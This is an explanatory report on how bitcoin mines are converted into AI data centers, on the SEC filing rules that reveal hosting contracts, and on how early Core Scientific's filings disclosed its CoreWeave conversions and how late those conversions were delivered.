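# Securities filings and hosting contracts as early evidence that bitcoin mines are becoming AI data centers

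## What changes when a bitcoin mine becomes an AI data center?

A bitcoin mine is an industrial site where thousands of specialized computers compete to add the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger, earning new bitcoin when they win. An AI data center houses the chips companies use to train and run AI. The two look quite different inside, but both draw enormous amounts of electricity in one place. Since 2024, a growing number of mining companies have been turning their sites over to AI, and one of them, Applied Digital, had signed leases worth $36 billion by July 2026 (South, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Are Turning Into AI Landlords*).

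Many of these companies are listed miners, meaning that their shares trade on a stock exchange and they must publish information for investors. Anyone who reads their filings can therefore learn of a conversion (turning a site built or powered for bitcoin mining into one that houses AI chips) well before the AI chips run. Knowing what physically happens at the site, and in what order, helps readers judge how useful that early notice is.

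### What a mine contains

Bitcoin mining is repeated guessing. A machine takes a candidate batch of transactions, adds an arbitrary number, runs them through a fixed formula called SHA-256, and checks whether the result falls below a target. Almost every guess fails, so the machine changes the number and tries again. Commercially, all that matters is how many guesses a miner gets per unit of electricity, so manufacturers make chips that do only this calculation, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). Core Scientific, a large US-listed miner, had about 151,400 mining machines running at the end of 2025, making some 18 billion billion guesses a second in total, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

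None of those machines can train an AI model. SHA-256 consists of shifts, logical operations and additions on whole numbers, in an order that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of fractional numbers, while holding intermediate results in fast memory and constantly passing them between thousands of chips. A mining ASIC doesn't need the hardware for this, so it doesn't have it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, rates AI chips by how many operations they can perform each second on 8-bit numbers, a measure on which a bitcoin ASIC would score zero. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it uses 8-bit numbers chiefly because most of the largest training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers.

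A conversion reuses none of the bitcoin computers. Industrial bitcoin mining runs on ASICs, while AI usually runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), which people have also used to mine other cryptocurrencies. Press accounts sometimes blur this distinction, as when Tully (2026), in *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*, writes of racks of GPUs generating bitcoin at the Canadian company Bitfarms.

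The conversion also reuses little of the building. Electricity makes up almost all of a mine's running costs, and an outage costs the owner only the bitcoin the machines would have earned, so miners build cheaply. Most mines have no spare power or cooling equipment, and no batteries, generators or fuel to carry them through a grid failure; some of the machines stand outdoors with little more than a rain cover, as Smolaks (2025) describes in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*. A miner can also accept interruptible power, agreeing to switch off when the grid runs short in return for a lower price, but few AI companies would want those terms.

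AI companies want a mine's grid connection. Smolaks names two assets that miners brought to the AI business, industrial land and abundant cheap power, and South reports that new utility connections take years to obtain. Public rules also suggest that power is scarce, which matters because South writes for investors in miners' shares and the miners have an incentive to describe it that way. In January 2025 Georgia's utility regulator adopted a rule letting the state's main power company impose minimum bills and longer contracts on new customers above 100 megawatts (MW). A Texas law of June 2025 makes customers above 75 MW contribute to the cost of connecting them and disclose any duplicate requests they have filed. Regulators usually need such measures only when many large customers want power at once. Core Scientific, which lists both rules in its annual report, held agreements for 1,426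 MW across ten sites at the end of 2025, equal to the output of a large nuclear reactor or somewhat more.

### From contract to handover

A conversion usually becomes definite when the site owner signs a hosting contract (also called a colocation agreement or data-center lease). Under this long-term agreement, the owner supplies space, power and cooling for a customer's computers. The customer typically takes a whole hall or building for ten years or more and must pay for the reserved power whether or not it uses it. In a modest example from mid-2024, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, took up an option for 70 MW at Core Scientific's sites for 12 years, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Expands AI Hosting at Core Scientific to 270MW*. Work was to begin in the second half of 2024, and the computers were to be running in the second half of 2025.

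The next step is financing, without which a contract may never lead to a building. CoreWeave agreed to pay for the building work and recover the cost through its hosting fees once the site was running. Other site owners borrow. Applied Digital sold $2.15 billion of bonds to build a single campus, according to South. These sums are far larger than anything the same companies spent on mining sheds.

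Owners then have to sell, move or scrap the mining machines, and the loss appears in their accounts. IREN, an Australian-founded listed miner, booked $140.4 million of write-downs in one quarter of its 2026 financial year, mainly for mining hardware that it was taking out of service. Core Scientific also writes down buildings and equipment when it commits to demolishing them, which it generally expects to do when it signs a customer, so the write-down can appear before demolition starts. Owners can also remove the machines gradually. Core Scientific planned to keep mining at sites under conversion to meet its existing power commitments, so an observer who watched only a site's electricity use might notice little change.

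Once the mining machines are out, the owner either guts the hall or clears the ground. The main engineering difficulty is heat. A rack (the steel cabinet that holds a stack of servers) in an ordinary data center uses 5 to 15 kilowatts, by Core Scientific's figures, while Smolaks gives 130 kilowatts and more for Nvidia's current AI racks. A 130-kilowatt rack gives off as much heat as about 85 household space heaters, which is too much for fans alone to remove. Builders instead pump liquid through cold plates mounted on the chips and send the heat to large cooling units outdoors. Nvidia planned racks of more than 500 kilowatts by the end of 2027, and Smolaks doubts that all the halls now under construction will be able to support them.

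Almost all of the backup power at a converted mine has to be new. AI sites often install generators with 1.2 to 2 times the capacity that the computers need, plus batteries to cover the seconds before the generators start, according to Creative Strategies' *From Bitcoin to AI*. The grid connection needs work too, because many mines depend on one or two transmission lines and a few transformers. A single fault can cut power to the site, so an AI tenant will want a second path for the power. The engineering firm Ramboll also says a bitcoin site may need electrical upgrades, better cooling and more resilient design.

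An AI data center needs much stronger network links than a bitcoin mine, which sends and receives very little data. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) considers robust fiber-optic lines critical in choosing a data-center site, and notes that the lines often follow major transport corridors, where old industrial sites may also lie. A remote mine beside a wind farm may not be near such lines, although Core Scientific says it typically gave its own sites enough fiber from the start.

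The chips go in last. Under most hosting contracts the tenant buys and installs them, but IREN buys GPUs itself and sells their use. Engineers then test the power, cooling and computers together, and the owner hands over the site in stages. At its site in Childress, Texas, IREN plans four blocks of 50 MW each. The Energy Mag reported that by August 2026 the company had delivered the first to Microsoft and was testing the second, with the other two due before the end of the year. A report that a site like this has opened could therefore refer to anything from a quarter of the promised capacity to all of it.

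### Refitted halls and new buildings

Converting a mine can mean refitting it or rebuilding on the site. In a refit, the owner keeps the mining hall, or at least its shell, and replaces what is inside. Core Scientific's 70 MW project was to modify existing infrastructure in this way. In a rebuild, the owner keeps little besides the land and the power. Ben Gagnon, who runs Keel Infrastructure (called Bitfarms until April 2026), told Tully of a plan to demolish the mines, sell the chips and build new plants on the same sites. Applied Digital did something in between. The company kept large mining operations but designed an entirely new AI building at Ellendale, North Dakota, with two separate grid feeds and 360,000 gallons of chilled water in reserve to cool the chips during a power cut. Smolaks calls the building the company's first facility not meant for cryptocurrency.

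New construction is easier to detect from outside than a refit. Free satellite images show cleared land and finished roofs, and Epoch AI uses them to date each stage of construction. A refit keeps the existing roof, but the new equipment tends to be recognizable. Modern AI data centers nearly always have rows of cooling units with visible fans, and usually a line of backup generators along the building. Epoch AI also looks for a substation, the fenced yard where high-voltage power comes in, but every large mine already has one, so the cooling units and generators are better evidence of a refit. Diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit in the United States, and the application may state their number and size before they arrive.

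Epoch AI can use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers draw. It expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to tell a large site from a small one. But photographs don't show who will use the chips. They also can't show the contract and the financing, which come first, so outsiders have to rely on documents for those earliest steps.

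### Megawatts, and how to count them

Filings and contracts can give different megawatt figures for the same site, all of them correct. Gross power is the total that a site can draw, including cooling and other overhead. Critical IT load is the part available to the computers. In the 2024 deal, Core Scientific was to modify 100 MW of mining infrastructure to give CoreWeave 70 MW of hosting. The difference roughly matches Epoch AI's assumption that a site not run by one of the biggest cloud companies needs a total of 1.4 MW for each megawatt of computing, or 98 MW for 70 MW of computing. Both figures describe the same halls, so someone who read "100 MW" in one document and "70 MW" in another could wrongly conclude that the project had shrunk.

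Reported capacity also depends on how far the project has progressed. Energized capacity has power connected, whether or not the customer is using or paying for it. Billable capacity is what the owner has handed over and is charging for. If the utility has connected all 70 MW in the example, but CoreWeave has so far accepted only two halls totaling 28 MW, energized capacity is 70 MW and billable capacity is 28 MW. A headline could accurately use either figure.

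| Measure | In the example |
|---|---|
| Gross power | 100 MW |
| Critical IT load | 70 MW |
| Energized capacity | 70 MW |
| Billable capacity (supposed) | 28 MW |

In March 2026 Core Scientific's managers told investors that they had energized about 350 MW but were billing for nearly 200 MW, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). They said they would report on a billing basis from then on. Treating the energized figure as working AI capacity would have overstated it by at least three quarters. Leased capacity was larger still. At the end of 2025 customers had leased 590 MW, of which 120 MW was billable, and by mid-2026 Core Scientific (2026) put the leased total at about 1,100 MW. The company also warns that other operators may define similar measures differently, so adding up megawatts across companies is risky unless the definitions match.

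Billable capacity is the most useful of these figures for timing because it marks the point at which a customer has accepted the site and begun to pay. Lead time is the time from the first public disclosure of a conversion to the first billable capacity. Slip is the time between the delivery date first promised and the actual one. If a company announces a conversion in June, promises delivery for the following June and starts billing in September of that year, the lead time is fifteen months and the slip is three. Slip adds to lead time, so a late builder has a longer lead time than a punctual one even if it disclosed its plans no sooner. Judging whether a long lead time reflects early warning therefore requires checking how much of it was delay.

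### Why early notice would matter to an AI agreement

No international agreement limiting AI is in force. Under the kind some researchers have proposed, each state would probably make a declaration, a formal statement of the AI computing sites on its territory or under its control. Other states would want a cross-check, a comparison of that declaration with evidence the declaring state did not write. Bitcoin mines would complicate such a scheme because they already have power, which can shorten the time needed to open an AI data center. Core Scientific estimates that a conventional large data center takes 18 to 24 months or longer from choosing the site to switching on the power, not counting the wait for a grid connection, whereas it expected its 70 MW refit to take about a year. The time saved is limited because a converted site needs much of the same equipment as a new one, and large transformers,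 generators and cooling systems can take 12 to 18 months or more to arrive. Still, a state could truthfully omit a bitcoin mine from its declaration one year and have a working AI data center there the next, so other states would need to learn of the conversion while the site was still a mine or under construction.

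## What must a listed miner disclose about a hosting deal, and how soon?

An American listed miner normally has to report its first big hosting contract within four business days of signing it. It doesn't have to disclose the negotiations, and it may have months before it must publish the contract itself. These rules mostly date from 2004, when the SEC rewrote Form 8-K, the report that a US-listed company files when a specified important event occurs. Before then, companies could wait until their next quarterly or annual report to disclose many important events, according to the SEC's *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2004).

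### The four-day report

A company must report a contract under Item 1.01 of Form 8-K if it is enforceable, material (roughly, important to investors) and outside the ordinary course of the company's business. The report gives the date, the names of the parties, any other important relationship between them and a short description of the main terms. A contract counts even if it depends on conditions, such as the owner first raising the money to build, so a conversion can become public before it has financing. The SEC (2017) confirms in staff answers about the form that subsidiaries' contracts count too, so a miner can't avoid reporting by putting each site in its own company.

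A company has four business days to file a Form 8-K, counted from the first business day after signing. The filing for a contract signed on a Monday is due that Friday, or the following Thursday if the contract is signed on a Friday, according to *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale. The SEC first proposed a two-day deadline with an automatic two-day extension. Some companies and their lawyers asked for as many as ten days, and the SEC settled on four with no extension.

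The SEC also dropped a plan to make companies report letters of intent, the non-binding documents that often come before a contract. Companies objected that disclosure would help competitors and feed speculation, and several said that few of their letters led to a completed deal. As a result, people trying to spot conversions early get somewhat less warning but avoid many false alarms.

A Form 8-K can contain little detail about a hosting deal. The SEC removed a specific requirement to describe how long a contract lasts and how it can end, so a company has to disclose those terms only if they are material. Item 1.01 also doesn't specifically require the site's address, its megawatts or its opening date. A miner signing its first twelve-year lease would struggle to argue that the deal's length and size don't matter to investors, but it has more freedom to omit details that would help someone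 find the building.

Item 2.03 covers debts and leases that the company takes on, including borrowing to pay for a conversion. The company must report the amount and the payment terms, usually within four business days of becoming bound. A long lease is also an obligation for the tenant, so a US-listed tenant may have to file its own report, but only if the lease is material to it. Item 1.02 covers the early termination of a material contract, which lets outsiders remove cancelled projects from their lists.

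Two more items can reveal that a mine is closing. Under Item 2.05, a company that commits to shutting an operation at material cost must describe the plan and say when it expects to finish. It might do this before it has found a tenant. Item 2.06 covers large write-downs, such as those on mining machines, but a company that decides on the write-down while preparing its quarterly accounts may report it in the quarterly report instead.

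Companies use Items 7.01 and 8.01 for news that no other item covers. Item 8.01 is voluntary. Item 7.01 exists because of Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000 in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading*. Under the regulation, a company that deliberately gives material information to analysts, or to shareholders who might trade on it, must give it to the public at the same time. The regulation doesn't require the company to tell anyone in the first place. It also exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so a miner can discuss a site with lenders, builders and a future tenant for months without publishing anything.

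### Which deals can go unreported

Under US Supreme Court rulings that SEC staff cite, a fact is "material" if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in making an investment decision, or if it would significantly change the total mix of available information. For an uncertain event, the Court weighs both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. Talks with a large tenant could therefore be material well before anyone signs. But US law imposes no general duty to disclose material information as it arises, and WilmerHale points out that Form 8-K doesn't create one.

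Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A 50 MW contract could double the value of a small miner but be negligible for a large cloud company. The miner would have to report the contract, while the cloud company that signed it with them probably wouldn't. For the same reason, if a large technology company bought a mine outright, the site could drop out of public filings unless the seller had to report the sale.

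If a contract was not material when the company signed it but becomes material later, the company need not file a Form 8-K, according to the SEC staff. It must instead attach the contract to the quarterly or annual report for the period in which it became material. The company must file a Form 8-K for a material amendment, even if it never disclosed the original contract. It is less clear whether the company must file one when a customer exercises an option already in the contract, as CoreWeave did for its 70 MW at Core Scientific in 2024, because exercising an option arguably does not amend the contract.

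The ordinary-course exception is likely to matter more as conversions continue. *How to Read an 8-K*, from the SEC's Office of Investor Education and Advocacy, explains that a company generally has to report signing a long-term lease if the lease is material, but a retailer that already has a chain of stores generally doesn't have to report the lease on one more. A bitcoin miner's first hosting contract is hard to call ordinary because it takes the company into a new business. By the tenth contract, hosting is an established business for the company, so the exception is more likely to apply.

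The SEC limits this exception in Item 601 of Regulation S-K, its rulebook for the contents of filings. Mondaq's *What Constitutes a Material Contract* describes four kinds of contract that companies must report even if they are ordinary, unless they are too small to matter. One is a contract on which the business substantially depends, such as an agreement to sell most of what the company produces. Another is a contract with an insider or a shareholder holding 5% or more, which could include a hosting deal with a tenant that has taken a stake in its landlord. The other two are contracts for large purchases or sales of property and important leases on property that the company itself rents.

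So a miner with one dominant tenant would still have to report that tenant's contract. The requirement is less likely to cover a medium-sized deal at a company that already has many. A 70 MW lease would be the entire hosting business of a miner that had just started hosting, but only about 6% of the 1,100 MW that Core Scientific had leased by mid-2026. A company in Core Scientific's position might well announce a new 70 MW lease anyway, to please its shareholders. If it didn't, the lease might first appear as a slightly larger total in a quarterly report, without showing which site had changed.

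### When the contract itself appears

A company doesn't have to attach the contract to its Form 8-K. It can wait until it files the quarterly report (Form 10-Q) or annual report (Form 10-K) covering the period in which it signed. PwC's *Section 202. Item 1.01* reproduces an SEC staff answer about a company that signs a contract in early April, before filing its first-quarter report. The company can attach the contract to its second-quarter report, because it signed in that quarter. Larger companies must file a Form 10-Q within 40 days of the end of the quarter, so the contract might not appear until August 9, four months after signing. A contract signed in early October can wait for the annual report, which is due 60 to 90 days after the end of the year depending on the company's size, or five to six months after signing.

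The SEC allowed this delay mainly because companies needed time to ask permission to hide sensitive terms. Since 2019 they have not needed permission. In 2022 the SEC staff said that secrecy was therefore generally no longer a good reason to wait, and encouraged companies, as a best practice, to file the contract with the Form 8-K. A company that waits for its next report still complies with the rule.

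Skadden's *Guide to Maintaining the Confidentiality* (2024) explains that Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K lets a company redact a contract term if the term is not material and the company customarily and actually treats it as private. In a hosting contract, that could cover prices, technical specifications or penalties for late delivery. The company first decides what to redact, but it must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can demand the full text. A separate rule keeps classified information out of filings.

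The same test should also protect the reader, because a company can't redact a term that is important enough to investors, however sensitive it is. But investors and arms-control inspectors care about different things. The number of chips in a hall may matter a great deal to an inspector but little to an investor who already knows the rent.

### A signed contract and a promised opening date

The main legal protection against false statements is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. It forbids a company, in connection with buying or selling securities, to misstate a material fact or leave out one that is needed to keep its statements from being misleading. The rule applies to press releases and conference calls as well as filings. Shareholders who sue must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

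Shareholders can rely on Rule 10b-5 much less when a company says nothing. In 2024 the Supreme Court held, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that shareholders can't use the part of the rule about misleading statements to sue over pure silence. The 2004 release also gives companies a limited safe harbor from legal liability if they fail to file a Form 8-K under certain items, including Item 1.01. The safe harbor lasts only until the next quarterly or annual report is due, and the SEC can still punish the company for the missing 8-K. In practice, a miner that misses the four-day deadline therefore faces more risk from the SEC than from its shareholders.

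A different safe harbor covers predictions. Congress created it in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 because companies were avoiding forecasts for fear of lawsuits. A company can usually defeat a shareholder suit over a forward-looking statement if it labeled the statement as such and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It can also win if the shareholders fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The safe harbor doesn't apply to SEC enforcement actions or to forecasts in the financial statements.

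Suppose a miner announces that it has signed a fifteen-year lease for 100 MW and expects to open the first hall next June. If the lease doesn't exist, the safe harbor for forward-looking statements won't protect the company, because it claimed the lease as a present fact. The June opening is a prediction, so if the hall opens in December, shareholders will probably lose a suit over the delay, provided that the company warned them about risks such as late transformers.

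Statements about progress fall in between, and courts can be lenient with companies that make them. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a federal appeals court considered Tesla's statements that it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, a target it missed by a wide margin. The court treated the statements as forward-looking and upheld the dismissal of the suit. A miner that says a building is "on track" may get the same protection.

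Filings are therefore more reliable evidence of a contract's existence than of its delivery date. Form 8-K also has no item for construction delays. A miner that learns in November that a hall will open late may not have to disclose this until its annual report, unless it materially amends the contract or makes a new statement that the delay would make misleading.

### Companies that follow other rules

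Some miners listed on US exchanges don't file Form 8-K or Form 10-Q, because the SEC exempts most foreign private issuers, meaning foreign companies that are either mostly owned outside the United States or largely run from outside it. Regulation FD doesn't apply to these companies either. Bitdeer, a Singapore-based miner listed on Nasdaq, filed its annual report for 2024 on Form 20-F, the foreign equivalent of a Form 10-K.

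Between annual reports, foreign private issuers use Form 6-K, which has no list of reportable events and no four-day deadline. The company must promptly give the SEC whatever it publishes under its home country's law, files publicly with a foreign exchange or sends to its shareholders. How soon a deal appears therefore depends partly on the home country, although US exchanges also expect prompt news of material events. The contract itself may not appear until the annual report on Form 20-F, which is due four months after the financial year ends, so a contract signed in January might not be public until April of the following year.

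The SEC may narrow this exemption. In June 2025 it asked for comments on whether its definition of a foreign private issuer still covered the companies it was meant to help (SEC 2025). Blomquist and Bartz, in *SEC Reassesses Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility*, expected that tighter standards could leave fewer companies eligible. By mid-2026 the SEC had not proposed a formal change, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Foreign Private Issuers*.

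Canada's rules can require earlier disclosure than the American ones. A listed company there must immediately issue a news release about any material change, meaning a change in its business, operations or capital that it would reasonably expect to significantly affect its share price. It must then file a report within ten days. A board's decision to go ahead with a change can itself count as a change, so the duty may arise before the company signs anything. But a company can file the report confidentially if publication would cause undue harm, and keep it confidential by renewing the request every ten days.

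In Hong Kong, listed companies must disclose price-sensitive inside information as soon as reasonably practicable. They can stay silent about an incomplete negotiation while it remains secret, so letters of intent get much the same protection as in the United States. The stock exchange also generally requires a company to announce a transaction that reaches 5% of its size on any of several measures, which is easier to check than the American materiality standard. However, the exchange exempts deals that bring in revenue in the ordinary course of business, so an established hosting company could avoid this requirement too.

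### Would half-yearly reports change the timetable?

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. The report would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Companies would generally make the choice for a full financial year, and they would still have to file Form 8-K, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes. So the first public notice of a large deal would come no later than it does now.

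The change would mostly affect later disclosures. A company that signed a contract in early July could wait eight or nine months to attach it to its annual report, compared with a maximum of about six months today. Companies would also have to publish fewer updates on construction, spending and billable capacity. Many would probably keep publishing quarterly results, but they could choose what to include.

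The SEC also proposed on May 19 to give the smallest public companies more time to file periodic reports, as described in Baker McKenzie's *SEC Proposes Significant Public Offering Reforms* (2026). Only companies above a $2 billion threshold would remain in the top category of filers, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026). Small miners, for which a single conversion matters most, could therefore report it later.

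None of this had taken effect by November 24, 2026, when the proposal was still pending. Cahill reported considerable opposition to half-yearly reporting but expected the SEC to adopt the rules promptly anyway. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) criticized the proposal for overstating the benefits and understating the harms. If the SEC adopts it, the first half-yearly reports could arrive in August 2027, according to an example in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*.

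A comprehensive review of Regulation S-K, which includes the rules on filing and redacting contracts, could eventually matter more. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, ordered the review in January 2026, complaining that the regulation leads companies to disclose too much immaterial information (*SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). But the proposal the SEC published on November 13 deals with executive pay, and existing disclosure rules remain in force, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

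### One imaginary deal from start to finish

Suppose a large American miner, whose financial year is the calendar year, agrees to convert a mine for an AI tenant and promises to hand over the first hall by June 30, 2028. The table applies the current rules and assumes the miner discloses only what it must, as late as allowed.

| Date | Event | What becomes public | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
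| January 11, 2027 | The parties sign a letter of intent | Nothing | The talks, the tenant and the choice of site |
| April 5, 2027 | They sign the hosting contract | Form 8-K, Item 1.01, due April 9: the parties and main terms | The contract's text |
| June 7, 2027 | The miner agrees to borrow the construction money | Form 8-K, Item 2.03, due June 11: the amount and terms | Most of the building schedule |
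| August 9, 2027 | The second-quarter Form 10-Q is due | The contract, with redactions | Redacted terms, perhaps including prices and specifications |
| November 15, 2027 | The builder warns of a late transformer | Nothing | The delay |
| February 29, 2028 | The annual Form 10-K is due | The delay, if material, and the spending so far | Most of the detail about the site |
| September 11, 2028 | The tenant accepts the first hall and billing starts | Nothing, unless the miner announces it | The opening |
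| November 9, 2028 | The third-quarter Form 10-Q is due | The first hosting revenue, within a company total | Possibly the revenue from this site and who uses the chips |

The public learns of this conversion about three months after the letter of intent and 17 months before the first capacity becomes billable. Ten weeks of those 17 months are due to a delay, which the miner knows about for more than three months before it has to disclose it.

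Half-yearly reporting would not change the first four rows, because the contract falls in the first half of the year and the new Form 10-S would also be due on August 9. It would change the last row, because the miner could wait to report the first revenue until its annual report, due on March 1, 2029. Nearly six months could then pass between the opening of the hall and the first document that had to reflect it.

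## How early did Core Scientific's filings reveal its conversions for CoreWeave?

Core Scientific announced its first contracts to convert bitcoin mines for CoreWeave about a year before it began earning rent from any of the converted space. It didn't name the mines then, and outsiders may have had as little as six months' notice that the largest was in Denton, Texas. The contracts were real, but the company delivered the first 200 MW eight or nine months late.

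### From 16 MW to 590 MW

In March 2024 Core Scientific announced a contract to host up to 16 MW of CoreWeave's computers in Austin, Texas. The building had previously housed Hewlett Packard's hosting business, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*, so it was already a data center and not a converted mine. Core Scientific delivered the 16 MW by June 3, more than 30 days ahead of schedule. Later that month its chief executive, Adam Sullivan, cited Austin as a sign of what the company could do, but fitting out an existing data center is much easier than rebuilding a mine.

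On June 3, 2024, Core Scientific agreed to its first conversion contracts, under which it would provide CoreWeave with about 200 MW for 12 years. It published the news that evening, well within the four-business-day deadline for a Form 8-K. It planned to start work early in the second half of 2024 and have the space operating in the first half of 2025. It also expected the contracts to bring in an average of about $290 million a year, or $1.45 million per megawatt, which readers could later use to check its progress.

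CoreWeave also received options on more space and quickly used them. Core Scientific announced 70 MW on June 25, promised for the second half of 2025, and another 112 MW on August 6, promised for the first half of 2026. CoreWeave exercised the last option, for roughly 118 MW, in October. Austin's 16 MW and a later $1.2 billion expansion at Denton brought the total to about 590 MW. In March 2026, Core Scientific said it was on track to deliver all of it by early 2027.

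Core Scientific announced each successive deal further ahead of its planned start of operation. The lead time was at most 13 months for the June 3 contracts and nearly 23 months for the August option. Anyone following the announcements in the summer of 2024 therefore knew the tenant, approximate size and intended timing of a very large AI project well before it existed.

### Which mines was the company converting?

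The announcements gave much less information about location. On June 3 Core Scientific said only that it would modify "multiple existing, owned sites." At the time it had eight operating data centers in Georgia, Kentucky, North Carolina, North Dakota and Texas, and said it judged sites for AI partly by how close they were to major cities and fiber lines. A reader could draw up a short list from this but couldn't tell which mines would be converted for CoreWeave. The August announcement gave the number of sites as five but still didn't name them.

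Denton would not have been an obvious choice for conversion, because it looked like a mine that was still growing. Core Scientific announced a 72 MW expansion of bitcoin mining there in April 2024 and reported finishing it in its update for June, which also included 270 MW of contracts with CoreWeave, according to Futu's *Core Scientific Announces It Secured A High-Performance Computing Hosting Contracts With CoreWeave*.

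By November 20, 2024, Core Scientific had publicly identified Denton as a conversion. TheMinerMag's *Core Converts Denton Bitcoin Mine to HPC, Secures Expansion Capacity* (2024) reported that the city council had just approved changes to the company's land lease and power contract. The changes increased the leased land from 31 acres to 78 and the available power from 297 MW to 394 MW. Work had probably already begun by then. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) dates the start of construction to November 1, based on records from the Texas agency that registers building projects.

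The other clear conversion is at Marble, North Carolina. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026) matches this former mine to the 70 MW option of June 25, 2024. The announcement of the option didn't mention Marble, so Epoch AI also used Core Scientific's investor day that month and its presentation for the first quarter of 2025. The public could have identified the site almost immediately if the investor day made the connection clear, but only after most of a year if the presentation was the first to do so.

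Some of CoreWeave's space was never in a mine. In November 2024 Core Scientific reported leasing a data center in Alabama with 11 MW of critical IT load, expandable to 66 MW, according to MarketBeat (2024). It also broke ground on a 100 MW facility in Muskogee, Oklahoma, which the Oklahoma Department of Commerce described as a site in development. The Georgia project is harder to classify because Core Scientific had a mine in Dalton, but Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350MW, Secures 590MW CoreWeave Build for Early 2027 Completion* lists the AI project in Georgia as a new campus.

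Denton has about 260 MW under contract and Marble about 65 MW. Together they account for about 325 MW, or 55%, of the 590 MW CoreWeave deal, so counting the whole deal as converted mining capacity could overstate the conversions considerably.

| Site | Earlier use | First disclosure | First billable capacity | Lead time | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, Texas | Data center | March 2024 | By June 3, 2024 | Under 3 months | None; over 30 days early |
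| Denton, Texas | Bitcoin mine | June 3, 2024, unnamed; named by November 20 | About May 31, 2025 | About 12 months, or 6 from the November naming | About 6 months for the contracted capacity, if a target of late 2025 applied to Denton |
| Marble, North Carolina | Bitcoin mine | June 25, 2024, unnamed | By March 13, 2026 | Up to 21 months | Up to 4 months for the full 65 MW |

The Denton lead time assumes that the site was part of the June 3 contracts, which is not clear from the announcement. The site's first billable capacity was also very small. Epoch AI counts 8 MW at the end of May 2025, 67 MW at the end of that year and 262 MW by early July 2026. The lead time is much longer than the table suggests if it is measured to the day when most of the chips could run.

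At Marble, Core Scientific had handed over two of the three halls, totaling 37 MW, by March 13, 2026, and the third by May 6. The first two may have opened on time, because the company had 120 MW billable at the end of 2025, and subtracting Denton's 67 MW and Austin's 16 MW leaves 37 MW. But some of that remainder could have been in Alabama or Oklahoma.

### How late were the megawatts?

The next table uses company-wide totals to avoid having to match contracts to sites. For each 2024 announcement, it shows the running total of capacity that Core Scientific had promised and the date when its billable capacity reached that total.

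| Total promised | Promised by the end of | Billing reached this level | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | June 2025 | March 2026 | 8 to 9 months |
| 270 MW | December 2025 | Between May 6 and June 30, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| 382 MW | June 2026 | By June 30, 2026 | None |

The promised totals exclude Austin, while the billing figures probably include it. Adding Austin's 16 MW to each target makes little difference. The third target would rise to 398 MW. Billing reached 395 MW in the second quarter of 2026 and 437 MW by mid-July, so Core Scientific would have missed that target by about two weeks at most.

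The company therefore fell far behind schedule and then caught up. Taken literally, the June 2024 announcement implied 200 MW of AI computing in the summer of 2025, when only a small fraction of that capacity existed. The August announcement was almost exactly right about the total for mid-2026, though not necessarily about its location.

Core Scientific also set a target of 250 MW billable by the end of 2025. It repeated that target in its quarterly report of October 24, 2025, less than ten weeks before the deadline, but ended the year with 120 MW, less than half. It was billing for just under 200 MW in early March 2026 and 243 MW when it reported its first-quarter results in May, so the target slipped by more than four months.

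The same October report contained strong evidence that the company would miss the target. AI hosting revenue was $15.0 million in the third quarter, or about $60 million a year. At the annual $1.45 million per megawatt that Core Scientific had estimated in June 2024, that corresponds to only about 41 MW. Reaching 250 MW from there would have required roughly a sixfold increase in three months, although some halls may have opened late in the quarter and earned little, so the true capacity at the end of September could have been higher. Earlier revenue also suggested that the company was behind schedule. It rose only from $10.3 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $10.6 million in the second quarter of 2025, although the first 200 MW should have been operating by the end of that quarter.

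A filing's date can also mislead. In 2026 the company reissued the October report as Core Scientific's *Form 10-Q/A*, an amended quarterly report, to correct its accounts. The amendment still said the company expected 250 MW by the end of 2025, although that date had passed. Core Scientific explained that it hadn't updated the original forecasts, but a person or program collecting the latest filings could easily mistake the old forecast for a current one.

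*Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by November 5, 2026, Core Scientific was billing CoreWeave for 485 MW at five campuses and testing roughly 100 MW more. The second phase at Dalton was due by early 2027. The final date looks achievable, since the space already in testing would nearly complete the 590 MW.

### The delay at Denton

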